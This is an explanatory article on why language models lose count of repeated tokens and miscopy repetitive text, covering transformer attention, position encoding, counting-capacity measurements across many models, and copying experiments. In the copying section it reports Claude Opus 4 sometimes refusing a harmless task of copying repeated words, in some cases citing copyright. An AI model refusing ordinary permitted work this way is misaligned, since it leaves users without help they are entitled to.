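# Why language models struggle to count repeated tokens in long contexts

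## The task and the parts of a transformer it tests

Repeated-token counting is the task of stating how often one symbol occurs in a text that contains little or nothing else. Researchers use it to study large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which write text by predicting one small piece at a time. The task requires no knowledge of the world and has exactly one right answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models the prompt "How many occurrences of 'a' are in this sequence?" above a line such as "a, a, a, a, a, a, a". An accompanying instruction asks for a single integer without explanation, so the right reply to this example is 7.

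A person with a pencil can count a sequence of identical letters of any length by crossing out each letter and adding a stroke to a tally. If interrupted, they can resume at the first letter not crossed out. A language model cannot mark its input. It can only write new text after it, and a note such as "40 so far" is of little use because the letters are identical and the note doesn't show where the fortieth one is. Models count short sequences correctly, but most lose the exact count well before a hundred letters.

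An item is one occurrence of the counted symbol, and an identical-item sequence is a sequence whose items are all the same, like the row of a's above.

### Tokens and the context window

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, so the model receives tokens rather than letters. Tokens are strings from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. A common word is often one token, while a rarer one takes several. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, their description of a browser tool for looking inside models, that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum".

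In a counting task, the number of items can differ from the number of tokens. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, warn that a tokenizer may not split "11111" into five tokens, in which case the model never receives five ones to count. Experimenters guard against this in different ways. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models to count ten repetitions of a word such as "apple" and checked that the repetitions came to exactly ten tokens. Dai and Fan put a comma and a space between letters in their standard sequences and score the answer against the number of items rather than the number of tokens.

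The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. Current windows often hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a hundred comma-separated letters take up about two hundred, so lack of room does not explain the errors.

### What happens inside a layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Anything a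 layer adds to it, including a count, stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Every layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, but the causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the sequence "a, a, a", the vector at the second letter therefore cannot contain information about the third. Only the last position in the sequence and the positions after it have access to all the items.

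To decide how much each position takes from the others, the model multiplies every residual-stream vector by three learned matrices. The products are a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to $i$ by taking their dot product (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up), and divides by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in a key. This gives a score $s_{ij}$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

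$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights at position $i$ sum to one. The output of attention at that position is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight: $o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$.

In an example with invented numbers, the tokens are "the cat sat" and the query at "sat" is (1, 1, 1, 1). Each key has four entries, so the dot products of the query and keys are divided by √4 = 2.

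| Token | Key | Score | Exponential of the score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (3, 3) |
| cat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (6, 0) |
| sat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 6) |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights. The output at "sat" is 0.090 × (3, 3) + 0.665 × (6, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 6) = (4.26, 1.74). About two thirds of the weight is on "cat". The output is a weighted average, so each of its entries lies between the smallest and largest corresponding entries in the values. An average alone is not enough to determine how many numbers went into it.

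Vaswani and colleagues wrote that averaging reduces the "effective resolution" of attention. To counteract this, they ran several sets of queries, keys and values in parallel in every layer. Each set is called an attention head. One head may put most of its weight on the previous token while another spreads its weight over the whole text, and the layer adds all the heads' results to the residual stream.

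The MLP comes next. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (the original design set negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes each position without access to the others, so in a counting task only attention can gather information from the items. The MLP can then reshape what has arrived at a position, for example into something closer to a numeral.

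### Position, prediction and written reasoning

The softmax formula contains no term for word order. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) notes that without added position information, attention loses the order of the tokens, except for what the causal mask implies. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each token a vector that depends on the token's position in the text. Most models now use rotary position encoding instead, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*.

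Rotary encoding groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the angle is θ per position, the model turns a query at position 7 by 7θ and a key at position 4 by 4θ, which changes the angle between them by 3θ. The change is also 3θ for positions 107 and 104. The score therefore depends on the contents of the two tokens and the distance between them, but not on their absolute positions. Different pairs turn at different rates, so that both short and long distances affect the score. Su and colleagues also saw an advantage in the scores' tendency to shrink with distance. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) examines how Google's Gemma 7B uses rotary encoding and argues that this tendency is unlikely to be the main reason the method works.

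As a result, tokens have no absolute position labels that a model could use for counting. If the fifty-seventh letter were labeled "57", a model could find the count by subtracting the length of the question from the last label. Barbero and colleagues left questions about the n-th element out of their experiments because most leading models don't encode absolute positions.

After the last layer, the unembedding step converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A correct count therefore has to reach the vector at the final position in a usable form. If it exists only at an earlier position or layer, the reply will be wrong.

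With reasoning off, the model has to start its answer right after the prompt, so it must do the work in one pass through a fixed number of layers. With reasoning on, it first writes intermediate steps, which become part of the text that later predictions can attend to. Many recent models offer both settings with the same weights, and Dai and Fan compared the two in 77 such models.

### Counting, copying and retrieving

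Studies of these failures use four tasks that look similar on the page and ask different things of the model.

When a model counts a sequence of identical items, every item adds one to the total, so the model doesn't have to select among them. No single item records the total, so the model has to compute it from all of them. Because only items (and perhaps separators) follow the question, an exact measure of the sequence's length would work just as well as a count.

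That shortcut doesn't work when the model has to count only some of the items. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of counting how many times "a" appears in "a a b b a c c d a". The length is 9 and the answer is 4, so the model must distinguish the a's from the other letters as well as count them. Venkatesh included a similar task, in which one "banana" interrupts nine repetitions of "apple" and the model must count the apples.

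Copying requires the model to reproduce a sequence token by token. In ordinary text, it can find its place by searching the source for the words it has just written and continuing from there. Dai and Fan describe verbatim copying as a task without counting, because each token in the copy has a counterpart in the original. This is less clear when the tokens are identical, since the next token is always the same and the model only has to decide when to stop, which depends on the two lengths being equal. Barbero and colleagues use "copying" more broadly, to include recalling a single token, such as the last digit of a long row of ones that ends in a zero.

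In retrieval, the model has to find a needle, a relevant fact or record in a long text that otherwise has no bearing on the question. Attention suits this well because if one head gives nearly all its weight to the needle, the weighted average is nearly equal to the needle's value. Yehudai and colleagues argue that in theory a transformer of fixed size can do this for any length of text, and that counting is strictly harder because the model has to gather information from the whole text and extract an exact integer. Counting is an aggregation task, meaning that its answer depends on many or all parts of the input. A high score on retrieval is weak evidence that a model can do aggregation.

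### Tools for examining a model

A model can give a wrong answer because it never computed the correct count, or because it computed the count but failed to output it. To tell which happened, researchers examine the vectors inside open models, whose weights anyone can download.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a vector's entries plus a constant, which researchers fit to predict some quantity from the vector. Venkatesh recorded the residual stream at the last token of prompts with 3 to 15 repetitions and fitted a separate probe at each layer, testing every prediction on a prompt left out of the fitting. If the predictions are good, the vector contains the count in a form that is easy to extract, but the model may not use it.

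The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, rather than only after the last layer as the model normally does. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In a counting experiment, this gives a provisional number at each layer, so the researcher can see where it changes. The reading is approximate. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest early on, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens.

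Both methods leave the model's computation unchanged. To find out what a component does, researchers interfere with it. In an ablation, they remove the component and run the model again. Venkatesh, for instance, set the output of a single MLP to zero and checked whether the wrong count changed. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes ablation from activation patching, which replaces the component's output instead of removing it. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher records an internal vector while the model processes the first prompt, then inserts it at the same layer while the model processes the second. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that vector was enough to change the answer. If the answer stays the same, the information that mattered was somewhere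 else. Dai and Fan applied patching to counting. They replaced the vectors at the last eight to twelve items of one sequence with vectors from a sequence of a different length, let the sequence continue, and checked which sequence's count the model continued from.

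## How far models can count before they fail

In 2024, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5, then Google's leading language model, four counting tasks of increasing length. The model had to add up 1 + 1 + … + 1, count the ones in a row of ones, count the ones in a random row of about 70% ones and 30% zeros, and count how often a word such as "car" appeared in a sentence. Its errors grew rapidly as the tasks got longer.

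The most common answer by far was 100. When summing, Gemini was likely to answer 100 once there were about a hundred ones or more. This made it look more accurate around length 100, where 100 is nearly right even if the model hasn't counted. The improvement didn't appear in the rows with zeros, where the right answer at length 100 is about 70. Barbero and colleagues suggested that Gemini was doing a crude form of subitizing instead of counting. Subitizing is the psychologists' term for taking in a small number of objects at a glance.

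Researchers also asked Gemini to work step by step, with or without solved examples. One example split twelve ones into two groups of five with two left over, giving 2 × 5 + 2 = 12. Performance still got worse as the sequences got longer. To regroup the ones, the model has to keep its place among identical items.

In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (2025), Hou, Zorzi and Testolin found that newer models had similar trouble. They asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B to count between 10 and 100 repetitions of a letter or a five-letter word. None of the five counted reliably unless told to keep a written tally, and even then the models were much better at writing a word a requested number of times than at counting repetitions they were given. Errors grew with the number of items, although the wrong answers from the GPT and Gemini models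 were usually close to the correct count.

Language models can count very short lists accurately. *The Position Curse* (2026) tests Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on lists of up to 20 items and reports 96% correct counts for the version with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 100% for the one with 9 billion. Counting therefore starts to fail somewhere above 20 items, and finding the point for a particular model requires testing list lengths that are closer together.

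### Measuring counting capacity

Dai and Fan ran such a series on their 205 models, using the question about a row of comma-separated a's. In an instruction above the question, they told each model to count exactly and reply with a single integer, without words, punctuation or explanation. The models could not use tools such as a code interpreter.

The first row had one letter, the next had two, and so on, with one question at each length. Only the exact number counted as right, so answering 49 for 50 letters was wrong. Rows went up to 3,000 letters, but a scan stopped early once a model was clearly wrong more often than right.

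Each scan produces a list of right and wrong answers in order of length. Dai and Fan assume that the model answers correctly at one rate, $p_1$, up to some length and at a lower rate, $p_2$, beyond it, with $p_1$ above one half and $p_2$ below. The model's counting capacity (CC) is the dividing length that makes the observed list most probable. The best estimate of the rate on either side of the division is the share of right answers there. A stretch of $m$ answers, $c$ of them right, therefore adds the following amount to the logarithm of the list's probability:

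$$L(c, m) = c \ln \frac{c}{m} + (m-c) \ln \frac{m-c}{m}$$

If the list of $n$ answers is divided after the $k$-th, with $a$ right answers before the division and $b$ after it, the total is $\ell = L(a, k) + L(b, n-k)$.

Two rates always fit the list at least as well as one, so Dai and Fan accept a boundary only if it raises this value by more than $\ln n$ over a single rate.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers correctly at every length up to 40 except 12, and from 41 to 60 it answers correctly only at 50.

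| Division | Right before | Right after | $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 of 60 | – | −38.2 |
| after 11 | 11 of 11 | 29 of 49 | −33.1 |
| after 40 | 39 of 40 | 1 of 20 | −8.6 |

Dividing after 40 gives the highest value, 29.5 above the value for a single rate. This is far more than the required ln 60 ≈ 4.1, so the capacity is 40. Dividing just before the first mistake fits badly, and the rule also excludes it because the model is still right more than half the time after that point.

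Each length is tested with only one question, so "more often than not" means that the model answers correctly at more than half of the lengths in a range. Lucky guesses are unlikely to produce a high capacity. A model that always picked at random from four numbers, one of them correct, would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right at more than half of the first 49 lengths.

A stricter limit is the last length before the first wrong answer, which is 11 in the invented example. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) uses such a limit, the zero-error horizon, defined as the largest size up to which a model solves every instance of a problem. This limit is relevant to someone who cannot tolerate any mistake, but a single mistake determines it, and more testing can only lower it. Dai and Fan rejected the first mistake as a measure of capacity because in 284 of their 296 measurements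 the model still answered correctly at greater lengths.

A more lenient rule can give much higher limits. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, the first version of Dai and Fan's study from May 2026, let a model pass a length if its answers were off by less than 5% on average. By that rule, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reached 2,176 items, according to Dai and Fan's supplement in *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*. In the current version, which requires exact answers, the same model reaches 580 with reasoning off and 627 with reasoning on. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, has nearly the same exact capacity, 618 with reasoning off, but reached only 768 under the lenient rule. A model can therefore give good estimates at lengths well beyond those it can count exactly, and the gap differs between models.

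### Results for 205 models

Dai and Fan made 296 measurements because they tested many models twice, with reasoning on and off. Some scans ended because the model used up its limit of 8,192 output tokens, which gives only a lower bound on its capacity. In every scan that ended in wrong answers, the model lost count well below the ceiling. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4. The median model lost count after filling 0.045% of its context window.

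The table shows selected results. Dai and Fan scanned ten models five more times around the point of failure, and the last column shows the lowest and highest capacity from those repeats.

| Model | Capacity | Five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning on | 627 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 622 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 518 | |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 348–370 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 320 | 370–424 |
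| Claude Fable 5 | 317 | 328–341 |
| Grok 4.6 | 226 | |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 208 | 209–216 |
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning off | 179 | 159–179 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 152 | 152–159 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 101–103 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 96 | 96–114 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning off | 92 | 89–100 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70 | |
| Kimi K3, reasoning off | 54 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 | |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 12 | |
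| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | |

The newest models in the catalogue include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. The catalogue has no entries for GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

Median capacity has grown slowly. It was 35 for models released in 2023, 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. It rose 1.6-fold from 2023 to 2026, while the median context window grew about 80-fold, from 12,288 tokens to a million. The 2023 group has only four models, so it is a weak baseline. From 2024 to 2026, median capacity doubled and the median window grew about eightfold.

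Newer models do not always count further than older ones in the same family. Every version of Claude Opus from 4 to 4.6 lost count between 573 and 627 items, but with reasoning off, Opus 4.7 lost count at 158 and Opus 4.8 at 133. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost count at 208 and GPT-5.5 at 105, also with reasoning off. These drops are much larger than the differences in the table between repeated scans of the same model.

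### How counting breaks down

Claude Fable 5 gave the exact count at every length up to 317 items, apart from a few isolated errors, and soon afterwards it was nearly always wrong. The fitted boundary alone doesn't prove that the change was sudden, since the method produces a single dividing point even if accuracy declines slowly. Dai and Fan therefore pooled the five repeated scans of each model and averaged the results over neighboring lengths. Fable 5's accuracy fell from 80% at 313 items to 20% at 345. In the typical model, this fall spanned about a tenth of the model's capacity, but the span varied widely. GPT-5.4 went from 80% to 20% between 205 and 216 items, and GPT-5.6 Sol between 93 and 134.

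This pattern is evidence against the idea that models only estimate. If their estimates became less precise with length, near misses would appear early and become more common. Instead, the models give dozens or hundreds of exact answers before their accuracy collapses. Subitizing better describes what happens after the collapse, when many models give round numbers, as Gemini 1.5 did.

Some wrong answers are off by one to five items, and these occur at all lengths. Others are off by a constant amount as the sequence grows. Beyond about a hundred items, many answers are almost exactly 100 too high or 100 too low, or 50 too low. These answers still rise by one with each added letter, so the model keeps part of the count but is off by a round number. Still other answers no longer follow the length at all and repeat the same few round numbers.

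A model that counts correctly could still be off by exactly 100 if it writes one digit wrong, such as 197 instead of 297. To test this, Dai and Fan asked for the answer as English words, as four digits separated by spaces, or as the last digit alone. If writing the numeral caused the error, a different format should remove or at least change it.

When asked for the whole number, Gemini 3.7 Flash often answered exactly 100 too low past its boundary, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 letters. This error accounted for 32 of 47 wrong answers with ordinary numerals, 31 of 62 with words and 42 of 58 with spaced digits. When Dai and Fan asked for only the last digit, the model was right 233 times out of 240, at lengths up to 479. It therefore doesn't lose the hundred while writing the final answer, but it could lose it in the reasoning it writes first (a median of 1,800 tokens), for instance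 by leaving out a block of letters while counting in groups.

None of the tested models that answer immediately can count far enough to make hundred-item errors. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, makes a smaller version of the error with reasoning off. Its most common wrong answer was ten too low, which accounted for 11 of its 49 errors with numerals and 14 of its 42 with words. Using words instead of numerals had little effect on capacity. Across the seven models that followed the instructions, capacity with words was between 0.80 and 1.28 times capacity with numerals, with a median of 1.00.

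Models that lose count can also fail to reply with a single integer. This happened in 8.6% of 45,287 replies, mostly at lengths beyond the model's capacity. More than half of these non-integer replies were blank, mainly because a reasoning model had used all its output tokens before answering. In other cases, the model began counting aloud or copied the sequence back, as Mistral Medium 3.5 did when asked about 49 letters.

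### Changing the symbol or the separator

Changing the repeated letter or the punctuation between letters can greatly affect how far a language model can count, even though a person who can count 80 a's can also count 80 b's, or 80 a's with different punctuation. Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on has a capacity of 89 for a's separated by commas and 19 for a's separated by the section sign (§).

Dai and Fan tried eleven versions of the sequence on 16 models. Eight versions kept the comma and changed the item, using Latin and Greek letters, a double "aa" and two Chinese characters. The other three kept the "a" and replaced the comma with a space, a vertical bar or a section sign. Some of the results are below.

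| Model | a, comma | α, comma | a, space | a, § |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | 132 | 132 | 45 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 101 | 39 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 41 | 11 | 17 |
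| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 12 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

The section sign cut capacity to a third or less in five of the 16 models and made almost no difference in three. Replacing the comma with a space lowered capacity in all but one model. This may partly explain why Hou and colleagues saw so many errors below 100 items, since they put only spaces between their repeated words. GPT-4.1, which they also tested, has a capacity of 39 with spaces.

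Some versions use more tokens per item and so make the input longer, but within a model, the number of tokens per item accounts for only about 1% of the variation in capacity. In one model, the section sign added a tenth of a token per item but reduced capacity by three quarters.

Despite these swings, models that count far with one version generally count far with the others. Dai and Fan split the variance of the logarithm of capacity into its sources, using the logarithm so that a doubling from 20 to 40 counts the same as one from 200 to 400. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance, with a 95% interval of 50 to 88%. Differences between versions that affected all models alike accounted for 6%. The remaining 18% combines random variation between scans with effects specific to one model and one version, such as the section sign's effect on Claude Sonnet 5.

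The 77% depends on comparing very good counters with very poor ones. When Dai and Fan repeated the sweep on six open models with much more similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% of the variance and the version for 30%. When two models have similar capacities, which one counts further can depend on the symbol. A capacity is therefore best treated as a property of a model and a particular kind of sequence together. If models turned every item into an abstract "one more" and added those up, the symbol would not matter this much.

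Counting is even harder when the sequence includes items the model should ignore. When other symbols separated the target letters, the same six models' accuracy fell to between 10% and 48% at totals they handled easily in sequences of identical items. Hou and colleagues found that lists of varied words or letters were slightly easier to count than repetitions, but their models had to count every item in the list. Picking out which items to count is a separate difficulty, so repetition cannot be the only reason that counting fails.

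Other work in the same prompt can also lower capacity, although the evidence is thin. Dai and Fan gave Claude Sonnet 5 a chain of references to follow ("this word points to that word") before the counting question, and its capacity fell to 0.67 of the usual value in all five scans. Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity fell to 0.81 of the usual value when it also had to apply a rule to a grid of numbers. Extra text of similar length with an easy question left capacity at 0.90 to 1.03 of the usual value. Most of the heavier tasks had no clear effect beyond that of the extra text.

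### How repeatable the numbers are

The repeated scans in the table of capacities agree well, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 6% of capacity in nine of the ten models. This agreement slightly overstates the method's reliability, because each scan started at about 80% of the known capacity and could not have found a boundary below that. Five scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash that started much lower gave capacities from 290 to 394. Claude Sonnet 5, tested twice on the same sequences, scored 89 and then 64. Dai and Fan conclude that a single scan can differ from the others by 20 to 30%, and they don't interpret differences of that size between two models.

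Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off has a capacity of 102 in the main catalogue but 60 in the comparison of symbols, although both figures are for a's separated by commas. Small differences in the ranking therefore mean little, but the difference between 12 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 618 for Claude Opus 4.6 is far larger than this variation.

Part of the variation comes from randomness in how models choose their tokens. Researchers usually try to remove it by setting the temperature parameter to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. For 33 of the 205 models, the provider rejects or ignores that setting. Using it did not make the results more stable, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the ten rescanned models that accepts a temperature of zero, and its capacities varied the most.

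Most of these models also run on a company's servers, so outsiders cannot see hidden instructions or other settings and may not even know which model is answering. Dai and Fan tested thirteen model names sold by one reseller. The eight Claude names all had capacities of 460 to 480 and gave nearly identical answers, although the genuine models' capacities range from 92 to 622. The five GPT and Grok names all had capacities of 44 to 46. The reseller's operator then confirmed that a single Claude Opus model was answering under all the Claude names and a small OpenAI model under the rest.

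## Copying and finding items in repetitive text

Language models make mistakes with repetitive text even when the answer is already in the prompt. They misreport the last digit of a long row and make errors when copying repeated words. Their difficulty with repetitive text is therefore not limited to tasks like counting a row of identical letters, where they have to produce a number that doesn't appear in the row.

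### Recalling a single digit

Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones ending in a single zero, then asked for the last digit. The correct answer was always 0, but Gemini began to answer 1 when the row reached about 300 digits. It did considerably better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit, possibly because information from early tokens can reach the final position by more paths.

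Adding the hint "It's not necessarily a 1, check carefully" and replacing the constant ones with alternating ones and zeros both helped a lot. Both changes could have raised accuracy without the model reading the last digit any better, because the hint steers it away from the wrong answer and half the digits in an alternating row are zeros, which makes a guess more likely to be right. Barbero and colleagues also tried putting the question before the row, in two wordings. The wording affected accuracy, but Gemini eventually failed with both.

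### Copying thousands of repeated words

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests copying on much longer texts. Chroma sells a database for finding relevant passages to give to a model, so it benefits commercially from evidence that models handle long inputs badly. It has published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

Each prompt began "Simply replicate the following text, output the exact same text" and continued with one word repeated many times, except for a single different word, such as one "apples" among many repetitions of "apple". Other pairs included "golden" and "Golden", "orange" and "run", and "Golden Gate Bridge" and "Golden Gate Park", with each name counted as one word. Chroma tested seven pairs at twelve lengths from 25 to 10,000 words. It tried the different word in every position in texts of up to 100 words, and in roughly a hundred evenly spaced positions in longer texts.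 This gave 1,090 prompts per pair.

The report covers 18 models, including versions of Claude 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The copying test leaves out OpenAI's o3, because its output length could not be set, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, because its content filter blocked 60% of the tasks. The other models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, and could write up to twice as many tokens as they received, within their own limits.

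Chroma scored the copies by normalized Levenshtein distance. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, and normalizing usually means dividing it by the length of the longer text. This score can understate serious mistakes. A row with 999 repetitions of "apple" and one "apples" has 6,000 characters, including spaces. A copy that drops the "s" loses the only distinctive part of the text but still counts as 99.98% correct. A copy that continues with "apple" to twice the right length still counts as about 50% correct. Chroma therefore also checked whether the odd word was in the right place and whether the copy had the right number of words.

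All the models copied less accurately as the rows got longer. The Claude and GPT models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the start, especially in long rows.

Many copies had the wrong length because the model kept writing the repeated word until it reached its output limit. GPT-4 Turbo tended to write too many words in rows of 50 to 250 and too few in rows of more than 500. Its word count was more accurate at around 500 words, but this may only be where it switched from writing too many to writing too few. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote too few words even in rows of 50.

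Claude Opus 4 refused to attempt the task 2.89% of the time and GPT-4.1 2.55%, while Qwen3-8B made no attempt 4.21% of the time. Claude Opus 4 sometimes cited copyright, and at other times it pointed out the one different word as an error and asked whether to correct it. A model that leaves out a single "apples" may therefore be correcting an apparent typo rather than overlooking the word, although this is less plausible when the different word is "run" among oranges.

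Other replies contained text that was not in the prompt, perhaps because models can process a token in a long repetition as if it were the start of a new text. The Gemini models typically started producing such text at 500 to 750 words. In one case with 10,000 words, mostly "orange", Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to what looks like part of a web address for a story about sheriff's deputies in Orange County, California. When copying 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach.

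Chroma excluded refusals and other non-attempts from the scores, so the scores overstate how often a user would get a usable copy. The test also can't separate the effect of length from that of repetition, because it has no rows of varied words for comparison. The results describe models available in July 2025, and one of the report's authors writes in a separate web note, also titled *Context Rot*, that more training may well make performance more consistent.

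### Newer models and varied text

Chroma's research page lists no rerun of the test, but two academic groups gave 2026 models similar tasks and included the missing comparison with less repetitive text. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy rows of 30 to 3,000 letters. Some rows were random, some consisted of runs averaging about a hundred identical letters, and some repeated one letter throughout. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on the repetitive rows.

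With reasoning off, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's. Guo and colleagues limited replies to 20,000 tokens. At four letters per token, the reply would have been four tokens short of that limit, so the limit probably cut it off. The model stopped too early on another row of 300 letters and returned nothing for a third row. In total, it gave empty replies to 69 of the 250 single-letter rows and 43 of the 250 rows with long runs, but to none of the random rows.

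In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the text length fixed and changed only the amount of repetition. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the row had 1,000 symbols, then flipped each symbol with a certain probability. At a probability of 10%, for example, about 66% of four-symbol blocks remain intact. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all copied less accurately when more blocks were intact, so repetition makes copying harder even when the text stays the same length.

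The same three models copied patterned rows of two symbols less accurately as the rows grew from a few hundred symbols to a few thousand, and often made exact copies well under 50% of the time. They also made mistakes in the more practical task of turning 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements into a Python list. The measurements came from simulated experiments, such as oscillations, so similar values kept recurring.

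### Keeping the place and knowing when to stop

A model uses attention heads called induction heads to keep its place by matching context. These heads predict the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the tokens just written. In a random row of 1,000 letters, the last five letters written almost always match only one place, but in "abcabcabc…" they match at every third position.

The alternative is to go by position and copy the fifty-seventh token after writing fifty-six. The distance back to that token depends on the length of the source, so it differs from prompt to prompt. With rotary encoding, a model can learn to look back a fixed distance more easily than one that changes with the input.

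To see which method models learn, Wen and colleagues trained a small two-layer model with rotary encoding to copy rows of up to 100 symbols. In a row of 100 that the model copied incorrectly, the head in the last layer attended to the right token and to wrong tokens nearby at regular intervals. Heads in the first layer attended to tokens at a fixed distance, which is typical of context matching, and to the markers around the source, which can supply a position. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model mixes the two methods. They suspect that large models do the same, because these also fail more often as length and repetition increase, but they did not look inside the large models.

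When a model copies a row of identical letters, the only difficulty is stopping after the right number. Guo and colleagues trained small transformers with different ways of encoding position on rows of up to 2,000 letters, including rows that repeat a single letter. The table shows the share of rows near that maximum length that the models copied exactly, including the end marker, averaged over three training runs.

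| Position encoding | Random letters | Long runs | One letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Sinusoidal (a vector added to each token) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Rotary | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| ALiBi (a score penalty that grows with distance) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Rotated values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rotary models' three runs differed widely on rows of a single letter, so their result there is uncertain. Still, all four standard methods did worst or nearly worst on these rows, even though the models had trained on such rows.

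The last method in the table rotates the values that attention averages, whereas standard rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys. Guo and colleagues also trained the same two-layer model with the same rotations applied to the queries and keys instead. On rows of one letter repeated 2,000 times, this version predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end marker in the right place. Rotating the queries and keys changes only the attention weights, and when all the values are identical, changing the weights doesn't change their average. Rotating the values adds information about each token's distance from a marker at the start of the source or the copy, which the model can use to determine when to stop.

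This model's rotations repeat after 5,005 positions. Its accuracy on random letters and long runs collapsed just beyond that length, which suggests that it had learned to copy by position.

Wen and colleagues instead gave each token a row number and a column number, with line breaks separating the rows, so that a token and its copy are in the same column whatever the length of the source. A one-layer model trained on rows of up to 100 symbols could then copy rows a thousand times longer without error. They also proved that an ordinary two-layer transformer with rotary encoding can copy by position over long ranges, given suitable weights. The transformer design therefore doesn't rule out exact copying, but training with the usual encodings doesn't reliably produce it.

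### Copying past the counting limit

Dai and Fan tested copying on the same comma-separated a's they used for counting. They required two models to pass an exact copy of the sequence to a tool that only recorded its input, then compared the number of items in the copy with the number in the prompt. They don't name the models in this experiment, but the counting capacities match those of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

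| Model | Counting capacity | Longest range of exact copying | Errors in longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | up to 420 items | 50 to 200 items missing |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | up to 448 items | up to 475 extra items |

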